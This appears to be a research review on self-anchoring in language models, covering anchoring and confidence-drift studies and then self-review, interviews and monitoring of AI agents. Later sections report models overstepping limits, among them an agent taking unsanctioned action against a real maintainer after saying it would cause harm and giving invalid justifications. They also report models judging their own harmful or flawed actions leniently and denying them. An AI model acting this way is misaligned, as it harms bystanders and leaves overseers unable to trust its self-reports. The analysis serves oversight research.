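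Famous questions are a poor test of anchoring in newer models, which can often answer them correctly without estimating. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models simulated real people in well-known psychology experiments. Anchors had almost no effect on their answers about the number of African countries. Gemma 4 31B gave the correct number, 54, more than 99% of the time, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave it 93% of the time.

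Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote less familiar questions and combined them with some from an existing set. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, and the prompt described them as output from an unrelated random number generator. Jhang calculated the anchoring index with logarithms:

index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

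If the true value is 600, the anchors are 900 and 400. A model that answers 700 after the high anchor and 520 after the low one has an index of 0.37. Qwen3-8B, a small model that ran without reasoning, had an index of about 0.95, so it nearly copied the random numbers. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and also small for two more recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many questions correctly that Jhang did not use them to test hypotheses about anchoring.

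Reasoning seems to reduce anchoring. Jhang cites two studies that found less of it in reasoning models. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested 11 models and also found less anchoring in larger ones. But reasoning models also tend to differ from others in size, training and knowledge. A better test would turn reasoning on and off in the same model, using questions it can't answer from memory.

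A model's confidence may affect its resistance to anchors more than its knowledge does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. Resistance to anchors is therefore not a reliable sign that a model knows the answer.

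These experiments show that a number in the context can affect a model's answer even when it carries no information, but they can't show how strongly the model's own earlier answers affect it. A random number is easy to dismiss, while a model's earlier answer is relevant, plausible and labelled as its own, and Kumaran and colleagues found that this label mattered. A model unaffected by a random number might therefore still stick to its earlier answer. The questions also differ. A model that has learned a country's population can recall it despite an anchor, but it has no answer to recall when an interviewer asks for a forecast for next year.

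### Finding the anchor inside the network

Some researchers have tried to find where in the network an anchor has its effect. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block that processes each token separately.

Owusu and colleagues turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. Each began with a sentence about a slot machine that showed either the anchor or, in the control version, a row of Xs. For one question, the right answer was 27 days and the low anchor was 15. The researchers measured the score for the right answer minus the score for the anchor. Suppose that this difference is 4 in the control version and 2 with the anchor. Activation patching would look for the cause as follows:

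1. Run the model on the control version and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the anchored version, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
3. Check the difference in scores again. If it rises from 2 to 3, replacing that component has undone half of the anchor's effect.
4. Repeat this for every other component.

This takes a long time for a large network, so Owusu and colleagues used a faster approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score difference changes with that output. If the output changed by 0.5 and the gradient is 2, the estimated effect is 1. This estimate is accurate only for small changes, so their best method averaged the gradient over several points between the two versions of the prompt.

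They then checked these estimates by keeping the highest-ranked parts at their control values and giving the rest their anchored values. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a high score means that a small part of the network can undo most of the anchor's effect, connections between components scored 0.92 to 0.97 and whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. We would expect connections to score higher because they are smaller units, but the result suggests that there is no single "anchoring component" to remove.

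Within each model, high and low anchors acted through nearly the same layers, which were middle and late in the Qwen models and earlier in the Llama models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, which Owusu and colleagues also cite, used activation patching and found effects in relatively early layers. Anchoring may have no location that all models share.

Armstrong looked for the effect of a model's own answer in its internal states. The difference between these states after "Yes" and after "No" forms a direction, a pattern of changes across many numbers at once. Armstrong averaged these directions over many questions, then removed the average direction from a range of layers. In every model, this left at most 17% of the first answer's effect on the second, while removing a random direction left most of the effect.

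In Qwen3 4B, removing this direction also reversed about a third of the answers to questions asked on their own, so the direction seems to represent a general tendency to say yes or no as well as the earlier answer. Neither study tested whether an outside number and a model's own answer affect the network through the same connections.

### Several estimates in one reply

A model can anchor on its own answer even within a single reply, because each number it writes becomes part of the context for the next. Jhang studied prompts that ask for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it is. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol was given a description of a keen birdwatcher and asked for the probability that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates were 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted average is 1.925%,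 close to the 2% it gave when asked for a single estimate in a fresh context.

These five numbers rise in order, which suggests that the model spread them over a range instead of estimating the probability five times. Because they aren't independent, averaging them can't reduce random error as much as averaging five answers from fresh contexts would.

Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems that required Bayes' rule, and by 2.05 points on problems about combining success rates in two groups. The second set also described the same facts as either success rates or failure rates, and asking for weights widened the gap between the answers to the two versions by 3.88 points. Jhang then compared the weighted and unweighted averages of the same five estimates, and their errors differed by less than 0.1 points. So the extra error came from asking for the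 weights rather than using them in the calculation. The experiment doesn't show why, and self-anchoring is only one possible explanation.

Asking for five weighted estimates also changed how strongly outside anchors influenced the models, but the direction depended on the model. Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

In a pilot, Jhang had models give a single estimate before giving five more in ascending order. On problems that required Bayes' rule, GPT-4o-mini had an average error of 10.9 points when it gave one estimate, 19.3 when it gave five in any order and 7.3 when it gave a single estimate first. The corresponding errors for Qwen3-8B were 29.9, 18.3 and 14.8 points. This is weak evidence because each condition had only four problems, but it suggests that an early estimate can sometimes keep later ones from becoming less accurate.

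## Changes in a model's stated beliefs over long conversations

A language model may state its confidence in the same claim many times during a long conversation, and the number often changes. Some changes are justified because the user has supplied a fact or pointed out a mistake. To distinguish these from drift, a researcher needs a standard for how confidence should change. Probability theory provides one that works even when nobody knows whether the claim is true.

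### The martingale test

Suppose that the ecologist gives a 60% chance that more than 600 pairs will breed next spring. Tomorrow a colleague will tell her whether the winter was mild. If it was, she will raise her probability to 80%, and if it wasn't, she will lower it to 30%. These plans are coherent only if she thinks a mild winter is 60% likely, because

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

If she thought a mild winter was 90% likely, she would expect to say 75% tomorrow on average, so she should say 75% today. In general, a coherent forecaster's expected next probability equals the present one:

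expected value of p(t + 1), given what she knows at time t = p(t)

If a person updates her beliefs rationally, her successive probabilities form what mathematicians call a martingale. News can move her probability either way, but the average change she expects is zero. Without news, her probability shouldn't change. A model's stated probability violates this rule if it rises from 60% to 65% to 70% while the user only says "go on".

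A model can pass the test and still be self-anchoring. For example, a model that always repeats its first answer never drifts. Less obviously, a model might pick between answers A and B as if drawing from a bag of three As and two Bs, returning each letter it draws along with another copy. Its probability of A starts at 60%, then rises to 67% after an A or falls to 50% after a B. The expected value after the draw is still 60%, so the sequence is a martingale, but the model's own random pick has changed its probability without providing any evidence. Across long lists of answers, the share of As would average 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A researcher would have to compare many lists to notice the self-anchoring.

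No one should expect a language model to pass such tests perfectly. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats coherence as a matter of degree, measured by how far a model departs from full coherence.

### A hundred answers to the same question

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, a question and asked for a list of 100 answers, one letter per line. They told it to pick each letter at random, according to the probability it assigned to each option, and to ignore the letters above. They then calculated its exact probabilities at each line from its scores for the possible letters.

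If the model had followed these instructions, its average probabilities would have been the same on every line. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning problems, the averages shifted over roughly the first five lines and then settled. A steady average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient, since individual lists could still drift in different directions.

The drift mostly disappeared when the researchers put "seed" answers at the top of the list. They got each seed by asking the model the question normally, in a fresh context. The seeds also had a large effect on accuracy, as the table shows for Llama on three sets of questions.

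| Share of questions right | TinyMMLU | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| List without seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| List after one seed | 59.2% | 77.8% | 74.0% |
| List after five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Asked directly | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief that it can't state immediately, and that a long list settles on it. The accuracy figures make this hard to accept. On CommonsenseQA, the unseeded lists settled on the right answer half the time, although the same model was right 78% of the time when asked directly. The list instructions were the same with and without seeds, so the 28-point difference came from the seed letters at the top. It seems more likely that the lists stay close to where they start, and that the seeds are a better starting point.

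A stable belief can also be badly calibrated. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 75 are right, the error is 15 points. Five seeds reduced Llama's drift on CommonsenseQA but raised its calibration error from 12.7 to 19.7 points. The error fell on the other two datasets.

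Kim and colleagues also trained models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, which reduced drift further. They point out that this training makes a belief more stable whether or not it is true.

### Predicting the change from the starting point

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the test into a single number. For many questions, they recorded a model's belief before and after it reasoned, then fitted the line

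change in belief = constant + M × first belief + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose a model starts at 20, 40, 60 and 80% on four questions and ends at 10, 35, 65 and 90%. The changes are −10, −5, +5 and +10 points, so M is 0.35. On each question, the model has moved further in the direction it already leaned, a pattern called belief entrenchment.

The models answered forecasting questions, assessed contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. Some models reasoned step by step and others debated a copy of themselves. A separate model read what they wrote and rated the belief expressed at each point. Scores above zero were common across models, subjects and prompts. On questions with known answers, higher scores were associated with lower accuracy, so the models were not just correcting initial beliefs that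 were too cautious.

The score is better at detecting growing extremity than ordinary self-anchoring. Suppose again that a first answer is a belief plus a random slip, and that the first answer pulls the second with weight w. Then

M = −(1 − w) × variance of first slips ÷ (variance of beliefs + variance of first slips)

If beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and slips have one of 10, M is −0.2 with no self-anchoring, −0.1 when w is 0.5 and 0 when w is 1. Stronger self-anchoring brings M closer to zero, and a model with no self-anchoring seems to overcorrect. Random slips lower M, so the entrenchment that He and colleagues found may be stronger than it looks.

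### Self-anchoring calibration drift

Harshavardhan used "self-anchoring calibration drift" to mean changes in a model's confidence as it builds on its own earlier replies, and predicted that confidence would rise. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, comparing conversations in which a question was followed by four neutral follow-ups with asking the question five times in fresh contexts. Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions but, because of the cost, used only 15 in the conversations with each model (five factual, five technical and five open-ended).

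| Change in confidence from first to fifth answer (points) | Factual | Technical | Open-ended | All 15 | Fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −9.4 | −3.2 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 | +0.7 | −0.6 |

Claude's confidence fell slightly (p = .029), and the changes in the other two models could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that models generally grow more confident by rereading their own text. It couldn't have shown a rise on the factual and technical questions, because confidence there started at about 98 to 100%.

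Claude's drop in confidence comes almost entirely from five questions. The published mean and standard deviation are possible only if its confidence fell on all five, so a single odd answer can't explain the drop. But Harshavardhan tested three models, and a simple correction for multiple comparisons raises the p-value to about .09.

It is also unclear what the confidence figures measure. Calculating the change in confidence from the first answer to the fifth requires a figure for both, but only one of the follow-ups, "What are you most and least confident about in your answer?", dealt with confidence. It came up once in each conversation, at a random position, and didn't ask for a number. Harshavardhan doesn't explain how this gave a probability at every turn. The question also isn't entirely neutral, because it prompts the model to look for weak points. After four requests for more detail,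 a model's answer contains more claims, any of which could be wrong, so somewhat lower confidence might be reasonable.

Several of the paper's statistics are inconsistent. Gemini's test statistic is 0.38 (p = .710) in the abstract and 1.47 (p = .164) in the text. The text lists Claude among the models whose calibration error rose, but in the table its error falls from 0.352 at the first turn to 0.320 at the fifth. The tests for changes in calibration error are described as comparing five turns, but their effect sizes fit a comparison of three groups of five numbers, so the analysis may have compared the three kinds of question instead.

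The calibration results from fresh contexts are the least believable. Gemini's error fell from 0.327 the first time Harshavardhan asked the questions to 0.005 the second time, and stayed there. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement that self-anchoring prevents, but repetition can't change the expected error when each context is fresh. Claude's and GPT-5.2's errors also dropped sharply after the first repetition. Three such drops are unlikely to be chance, so something in the marking or processing probably changed.

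Gemini's calibration errors within conversations probably reflect how the marker treated its answers to five open-ended questions, so they are not good evidence about calibration. The errors over the five turns were 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333. A model that is nearly 100% confident would get almost exactly these errors if the marker rejected 5, 3, 5, 1 and 5 of its 15 answers. The five open-ended questions had, by design, no single correct answer.

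### Longer conversations without the model's own answers

The length of a conversation can affect a model's confidence even if none of the model's answers are in it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave four open models from 2024 a series of clues about a secret city or object. For Bogor, in Indonesia, the clues might be that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in the south-east of the continent. After each clue, the model guessed and the researchers measured its confidence, leaving its earlier guesses out of the context.

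The model's confidence should rise as the clues accumulate. To check whether its confidence depended on the clues or just on the number of turns, the researchers sometimes replaced the latest clue with the filler question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes". The table shows some of the results for cities. The two measures were the probability the model gave that its guess was true and the probability it gave that the clues were sufficient to prove the guess.

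| Average confidence | Before | After filler | After a real clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess is true (Llama 3.1 8B) | 73.6% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| Guess is true (Llama 3.1 70B) | 88.2% | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Guess is true (Qwen2.5 72B) | 52.0% | 66.6% | 81.3% |
| Clues prove it (Llama 3.1 70B) | 14.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| Clues prove it (Qwen2.5 72B) | 65.0% | 53.2% | 52.0% |

For the smaller Llama model, filler raised confidence about as much as a real clue. For the larger one, filler had no effect on one measure of confidence and sharply lowered the other. Across all models, games and measures, confidence changed significantly after filler in 18 of 40 comparisons and after a real clue in 27. The filler may have conveyed some information, since "Yes" could sound like confirmation. Even so, a study of self-anchoring needs a control conversation of the same length, because a fresh context removes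 the extra turns along with the model's answers.

When Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced the series of clues with one summary, accuracy hardly changed. But in the object game, the larger Llama model's confidence that the clues were sufficient fell from 34.8% to 15.3%.

### Persuasion and reading

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user could talk three small models out of their answers to factual questions. One persuasive message raised Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error from 6.4 to 26.4 points on a set of trivia questions and from 7.3 to 21.6 on science questions. The models changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In 23.7% of the conversations where Llama's confidence rose, it switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

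The researchers also took the answer from each turn and measured the model's confidence in it with only the original question in the context. The calibration error for Llama then stayed between 7.0 and 9.4 points over five turns. So the conversation history was distorting the confidence measure, which was the average probability that the model gave to each token of its answer. One possible reason is that models give high probability to words they have just seen. An answer that already appears in the conversation would then get a high probability whether it is right or wrong, and whether the model or the user wrote it. The experiment removed both sides of the conversation together, so it can't separate their effects. The later turns also include only conversations in which the model had kept its answer until then, because the researchers ended each conversation once the answer changed.

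*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated opinions before and after longer tasks. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When the other model used persuasion techniques, GPT-5 changed 72.7%. After reading texts by political figures and writers, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated political opinions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% after doing its own research on the web.

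The two sets of tasks used different questions, so comparing them doesn't establish that talking changes a model more than reading does. For the safety questions, Geng and colleagues deliberately chose cases on which two models disagreed, so at least one of the models might have been easy to persuade. A debate also combines the other model's arguments with the model's own defence of its position. The models' choices of action also shifted, though not always by the same amount. GPT-5 changed 40.6% of its choices after debating.

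### Rising confidence in debates

In a debate, a researcher can detect unjustified confidence without knowing who deserves to win. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100% and average 50%. A good argument should raise one side's confidence and lower the other's. If their average confidence rises above 50%, at least one side is overconfident.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models on six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and privately stated its chance of winning after each. They then ran three more sets of 60 debates in which each model faced a copy of itself.

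| Average stated chance of winning | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies that knew their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Copies that saw each other's figures | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with confidence of 75% or higher. But more than two-thirds of the excess over 50% was overconfidence already present after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case. Only the further rise of about 10 points is drift.

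The models' own words are a plausible cause of that rise. When a model stated its chances, it had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so it had always seen one more speech for its side than against it. A coherent debater would allow for this by expecting the missing speech to be about as good as its own. The models had also spent the whole debate giving reasons why they should win. When Prasad and Nguyen told them to also consider how the opponent could win, confidence rose by only 3.1 percentage points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. Similar prompts reduced anchoring in people.

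But models might become more confident in any debate they take part in, even if they can't see what they have said. The experiment could have tested this by giving a model a transcript in which someone else had written its side's speeches, or by presenting the model's own speeches as another debater's, but it did neither.

### Separating a model's own words from other influences

The studies of conversations, lists and debates differ in what they add to the context.

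| | Model's earlier answers visible | New information | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | yes | none | none |
| Harshavardhan | yes | none | little |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | no | clues or filler | none |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | yes | user's arguments | strong |
| Geng and colleagues (debates) | yes | opponent's arguments | strong |
| Prasad and Nguyen | yes | opponent's arguments | strong |

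Only Kim and colleagues' lists and Harshavardhan's conversations come close to isolating the model's own words. Neither study kept the rest of the context the same while hiding the earlier answers, as Kumaran and colleagues did for a single follow-up. A researcher could extend that design to a long conversation by running four versions of it, all with the same number of turns. Suppose that they produce these results:

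| Final confidence in the first answer (invented) | Neutral messages | Arguments against the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers hidden | 60% | 45% |
| Earlier answers visible | 68% | 62% |

Seeing its own earlier answers raises the model's confidence by 8 points when the messages are neutral and by 17 when they contain opposing arguments. The arguments lower confidence by 15 points when the earlier answers are hidden but by 6 when they are visible. A researcher who tested the model only with its answers visible might conclude that it was hard to persuade, when it was holding on to its earlier answers. Whether that is good depends on whether the arguments are sound, so the researcher should include both sound and unsound ones.

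### Adaptive benchmarks and questionnaires

Researchers also ask models long series of *different* questions. An adaptive benchmark, like some school exams, gives a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, so it needs fewer questions to estimate ability. If the software asks each question in a fresh context, earlier answers can affect the result only by changing which questions the model gets.

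Selection does less harm here than in bisection, because the scoring allows for mistakes. Suppose a model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong model gets 80% of hard questions and 95% of easy ones right, while a weak model gets 40% and 80%. If a strong model gets its first hard question wrong, the estimated chance that it is strong falls from 50% to 25%. A correct answer to an easy question then raises the chance to 28%, and correct answers to two more hard questions raise it to 61%. The early mistake means the test needs a few more questions, but it doesn't rule out the right conclusion.

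This calculation assumes that a model of a given ability answers each question independently. The assumption is reasonable when each question is asked in a fresh context, but doubtful in a single session, where every earlier answer remains in the context. This is a particular problem for questionnaires about personality or politics, because researchers often treat consistent answers as evidence of a real trait.

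Suppose a questionnaire has ten statements, all worded so that agreement indicates the same trait, and a model agrees with each one 60% of the time in a fresh context. If each statement is given in its own context, the model will agree with six on average, and with nine or ten in about 5% of runs. If a researcher instead gives all ten in one session, and the model repeats its previous answer half the time and otherwise answers afresh, it will still agree with six on average, but with nine or ten in about 18% of runs. A researcher who ran the session once and got nine might report a strong trait in a model that has only a slight leaning.

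The error can also go the other way, making a model's answers look less consistent than its beliefs. Armstrong found that a "Yes" to one question often made a "Yes" to a related question less likely. Randomising the order of the statements wouldn't remove either effect, because earlier answers would still be in the context. The researcher would also have to give the same questionnaire in fresh contexts and compare how much the total score varies between runs.

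## Follow-up questions in the oversight of AI systems

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running code, sending email or editing files. Someone then has to find out what the agent did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, says it is typical to have one model review another's actions and written reasoning. An overseer can also ask the agent what it did. This takes little effort because the agent's context already contains a record of the task, but that context also contains everything the agent has said about it.

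Suppose the seabird agency has an agent remove duplicate entries from its records. The agent deletes 40 entries, including six that weren't duplicates. An overseer asks whether it compared each entry with the original field notes, and it says yes, although it compared only a few. The overseer then asks how it made the comparison and which entries were hardest to judge. Both questions presuppose that the first answer was true, so each reply adds detail about comparisons that the agent mostly didn't make.

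### Ways of questioning a model

The simplest method is self-review. For example, a coding agent might write a patch (a proposed change to a program) and then rate whether the patch is safe to use. The overseer can ask the agent to include this rating in the same reply as the patch, or ask for it in a follow-up message.

Developers and outside groups also interview models before release. In 2025, the nonprofit Eleos AI interviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 about its possible welfare. In a related practice, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

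Automated auditors interview models without a human interviewer. Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in 2025, gives a model called the auditor a short description of a scenario. The auditor plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use, and chooses each message based on the last reply. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. Rewinding removes the later replies from the tested model's context but not from the auditor's.

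| Method | Who chooses the next question | Model's earlier answers in view? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating in the same reply | Nobody, as the request is fixed | Yes |
| Follow-up after a task | The overseer | Yes |
| Interview before release | The interviewer | Yes, within a session |
| Automated auditor | Another model | Yes, unless the auditor rewinds |
| Separate monitor reading the record | Nobody, as the instructions are fixed | No, because the monitor hasn't given any |

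Audits can be long. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran 100 scenarios through AISI's internal version of Petri, with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor, and didn't shorten the conversations along the way. In runs that used the full budget of 200 auditor turns, the tested model typically took between 146 and 196 turns of its own, so it ended with a very long record of what it had said and done.

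### How models rate their own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models judge an action more leniently when it appears in the conversation as their own. They used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2024 or 2025. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the patches were to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers compared three formats:

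- **Fresh context:** the patch appears in the user's message, and the model rates it.
- **Previous turn:** the patch appears as the model's last reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

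| Format | AUROC | Good–bad pairs in the wrong order | Bad patches accepted (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1% | 2% |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8% | 24% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11% | 33% |

The last column shows why a drop from 0.99 to 0.92 matters. Its figures assume that the ratings of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width and the developer sets the pass mark to accept 90% of good patches. The AUROC figures seem to come from GPT-5's ratings of its own patches, not from all ten models.

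The ratings distinguished good patches from bad ones less well because ratings of bad patches rose more. This could partly be a ceiling effect, since patches that already had high ratings had little room to rise. But developers need reviews mainly to catch bad patches, so the leniency appeared where it did the most harm. In a related experiment, one setting made models five times more likely to approve patches with security flaws.

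The shift was sometimes extreme. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the disclosure was its own earlier action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. In some computer-use tests, models refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, and the researchers left these cases out. The measured shifts therefore exclude some of the models least willing to defend what they had supposedly done.

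This is self-anchoring in a broad sense. A model that offers a patch as a solution has in effect already said that it works, and its later rating moves towards that answer. The first answer isn't a number, so we can't calculate an anchoring weight. The shift is hard to justify, because the patch is identical in every format and the ratings from fresh contexts were more accurate when checked against the tests.

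### What causes the leniency

A preference for their own coding style can't explain why models rate their own patches higher in a follow-up than in a fresh context, because the style is the same in both. Follow-up questions might also sound less strict, so Khullar and colleagues had models rate other models' patches in the same formats. The shifts were much smaller and often vanished. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, for example, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as its own.

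Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect on its rating. In fresh contexts, its average rating usually differed by no more than half a point out of 10 between prompts that called the patch its own, attributed it to another model or named no author. By contrast, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stopped favouring a visible answer when the prompt attributed it to another model. So an authorship label may be able to stop a model from favouring an answer but unable to make it favour one.

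The results were less uniform for work that the models hadn't produced. Khullar and colleagues also presented the same essays either neutrally or as the model's own. Seven of the ten models judged "their own" essays more harshly on average. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B. In tests of risky computer use, however, models were sometimes more lenient about actions that only appeared to be theirs.

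Varying how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security of code had no consistent effect on the bias. The researchers suggest that where the bias did weaken, long reasoning may have made the original patch seem less like the model's own recent work.

A developer could easily miss this problem because monitors are usually tested on a fixed set of examples, most of which the monitor didn't write. In such a test, the follow-up format looks as good as a fresh context. If the developer then chooses a pass mark from those results and has the model review its own work, the model will accept more bad patches than the developer expected from the test.

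Khullar and colleagues used short, simple interactions, so the size of the bias in a real task with hundreds of steps is unknown. The models they tested are also several generations old.

### Are consistent answers sincere?

A rating can be checked against the software's tests, but an overseer often has nothing to check an interview against. Consistency is then a tempting substitute. The argument goes like this:

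1. A sincere model answers from a settled belief, so its answers agree.
2. An insincere model has to make up its answers, so it will contradict itself if the overseer asks enough unexpected questions.
3. The overseer will notice the contradictions.
4. This model hasn't contradicted itself.
5. Therefore, it is probably sincere.

The claim about insincere models is more plausible for people than for models. A person who lies has to remember every detail they have invented, and sooner or later they forget one. A model with its earlier answers in its context can refer back to them to stay consistent. Self-anchoring makes contradictions even rarer, whether or not the model is trying to be consistent.

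The argument also leaves out models that have no settled belief. Suppose the overseer asks the seabird agency's agent why it deleted an entry. In half of fresh contexts it says the date matched another entry, and in the other half the location. In a single interview it gives one of these reasons and then repeats it. It isn't hiding anything, but its consistency doesn't show that the stated reason was the real one.

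Whether the overseer notices a contradiction depends on the questions they ask. An overseer who builds each question on the last answer tends to ask only about the account the model has already given. "How did you compare the entries with the field notes?" invites more detail, whereas the overseer can check the answer to "Which files did you open?" against the computer's log. An automated auditor may have the same weakness. It is also a language model with its earlier messages in view, so it may stick to its first theory about the model it is testing.

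The table illustrates the argument with invented numbers, based on the assumptions that half of all models are sincere and that keeping earlier answers in view makes contradictions less common.

| | Earlier answers hidden | Earlier answers visible |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere models that contradict themselves | 5% | 2% |
| Insincere models that contradict themselves | 60% | 15% |
| Chance that a consistent model is sincere | 70% | 54% |
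| Chance that a contradictory model is insincere | 92% | 88% |

A consistent interview raises the chance that a model is sincere from 50% to 70% when its earlier answers are hidden, but only to 54% when they are visible, because nearly every model then answers consistently.

One defense of interviews is that contradictions are still informative, and the last row supports this. Models rarely contradict earlier answers that they can see. If self-anchoring made sincere models contradict themselves even less often, say 1% of the time, a contradiction would be *stronger* evidence than before. But because contradictions become rare, the overseer in this example catches only 15% of insincere models when the earlier answers are visible, compared with 60% when they are hidden.

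A contradiction between a model's answers doesn't show which answer was false, or that the model meant to deceive. Models may drop a correct answer when someone challenges it, so an aggressive interviewer can make a sincere model contradict itself.

### When answers and actions disagree

An overseer can learn more by comparing a model's answers with its actions. In July 2026, during a test of cyber skills at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against an uninvolved maintainer of a real software project. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated by replaying the situation in simulation.

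The researchers started from a summary of the task so far. Agents often work for longer than their context allows, so the software periodically replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. Compaction deletes earlier answers but can keep their conclusions. Here, the summary called real people "personas", which preserved the mistaken idea that these people were part of the exercise. The researchers replaced such wording with neutral terms, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They gave the model each version of the summary and either let it continue the task or asked it directly about the situation.

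With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still continued in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often took actions that they said, when asked, would cause real harm.

Interviewing the model alone would not have revealed this, because its answers were right. The researchers asked their questions separately from the continued task, so the model couldn't adjust its answers to fit what it went on to do. But the size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their own answers.

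Mythos 5's answers also changed during the task. In the 25 runs with every clarification, the researchers questioned it after each turn. As a run went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that its approach would help it complete the task. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the results of Mythos 5's tool use and judged that they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, evidence for a link in one, and neither in the other six. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid justifications as a run went on, such as treating the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the person was fake.

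This resembles a belief moving towards the model's own earlier output, but its earlier answers may not be the cause. If the researchers asked each question on a side branch, as they did in their other experiments, the model's context contained its previous actions and reasoning but not its previous answers. Järviniemi and colleagues instead favour motivated reasoning as the explanation, because training has rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. Such a model might defend its approach even if someone else had begun it. A researcher could test this by presenting the same earlier steps as another agent's work, much as Khullar and colleagues did with patches.

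### Training models to admit faults

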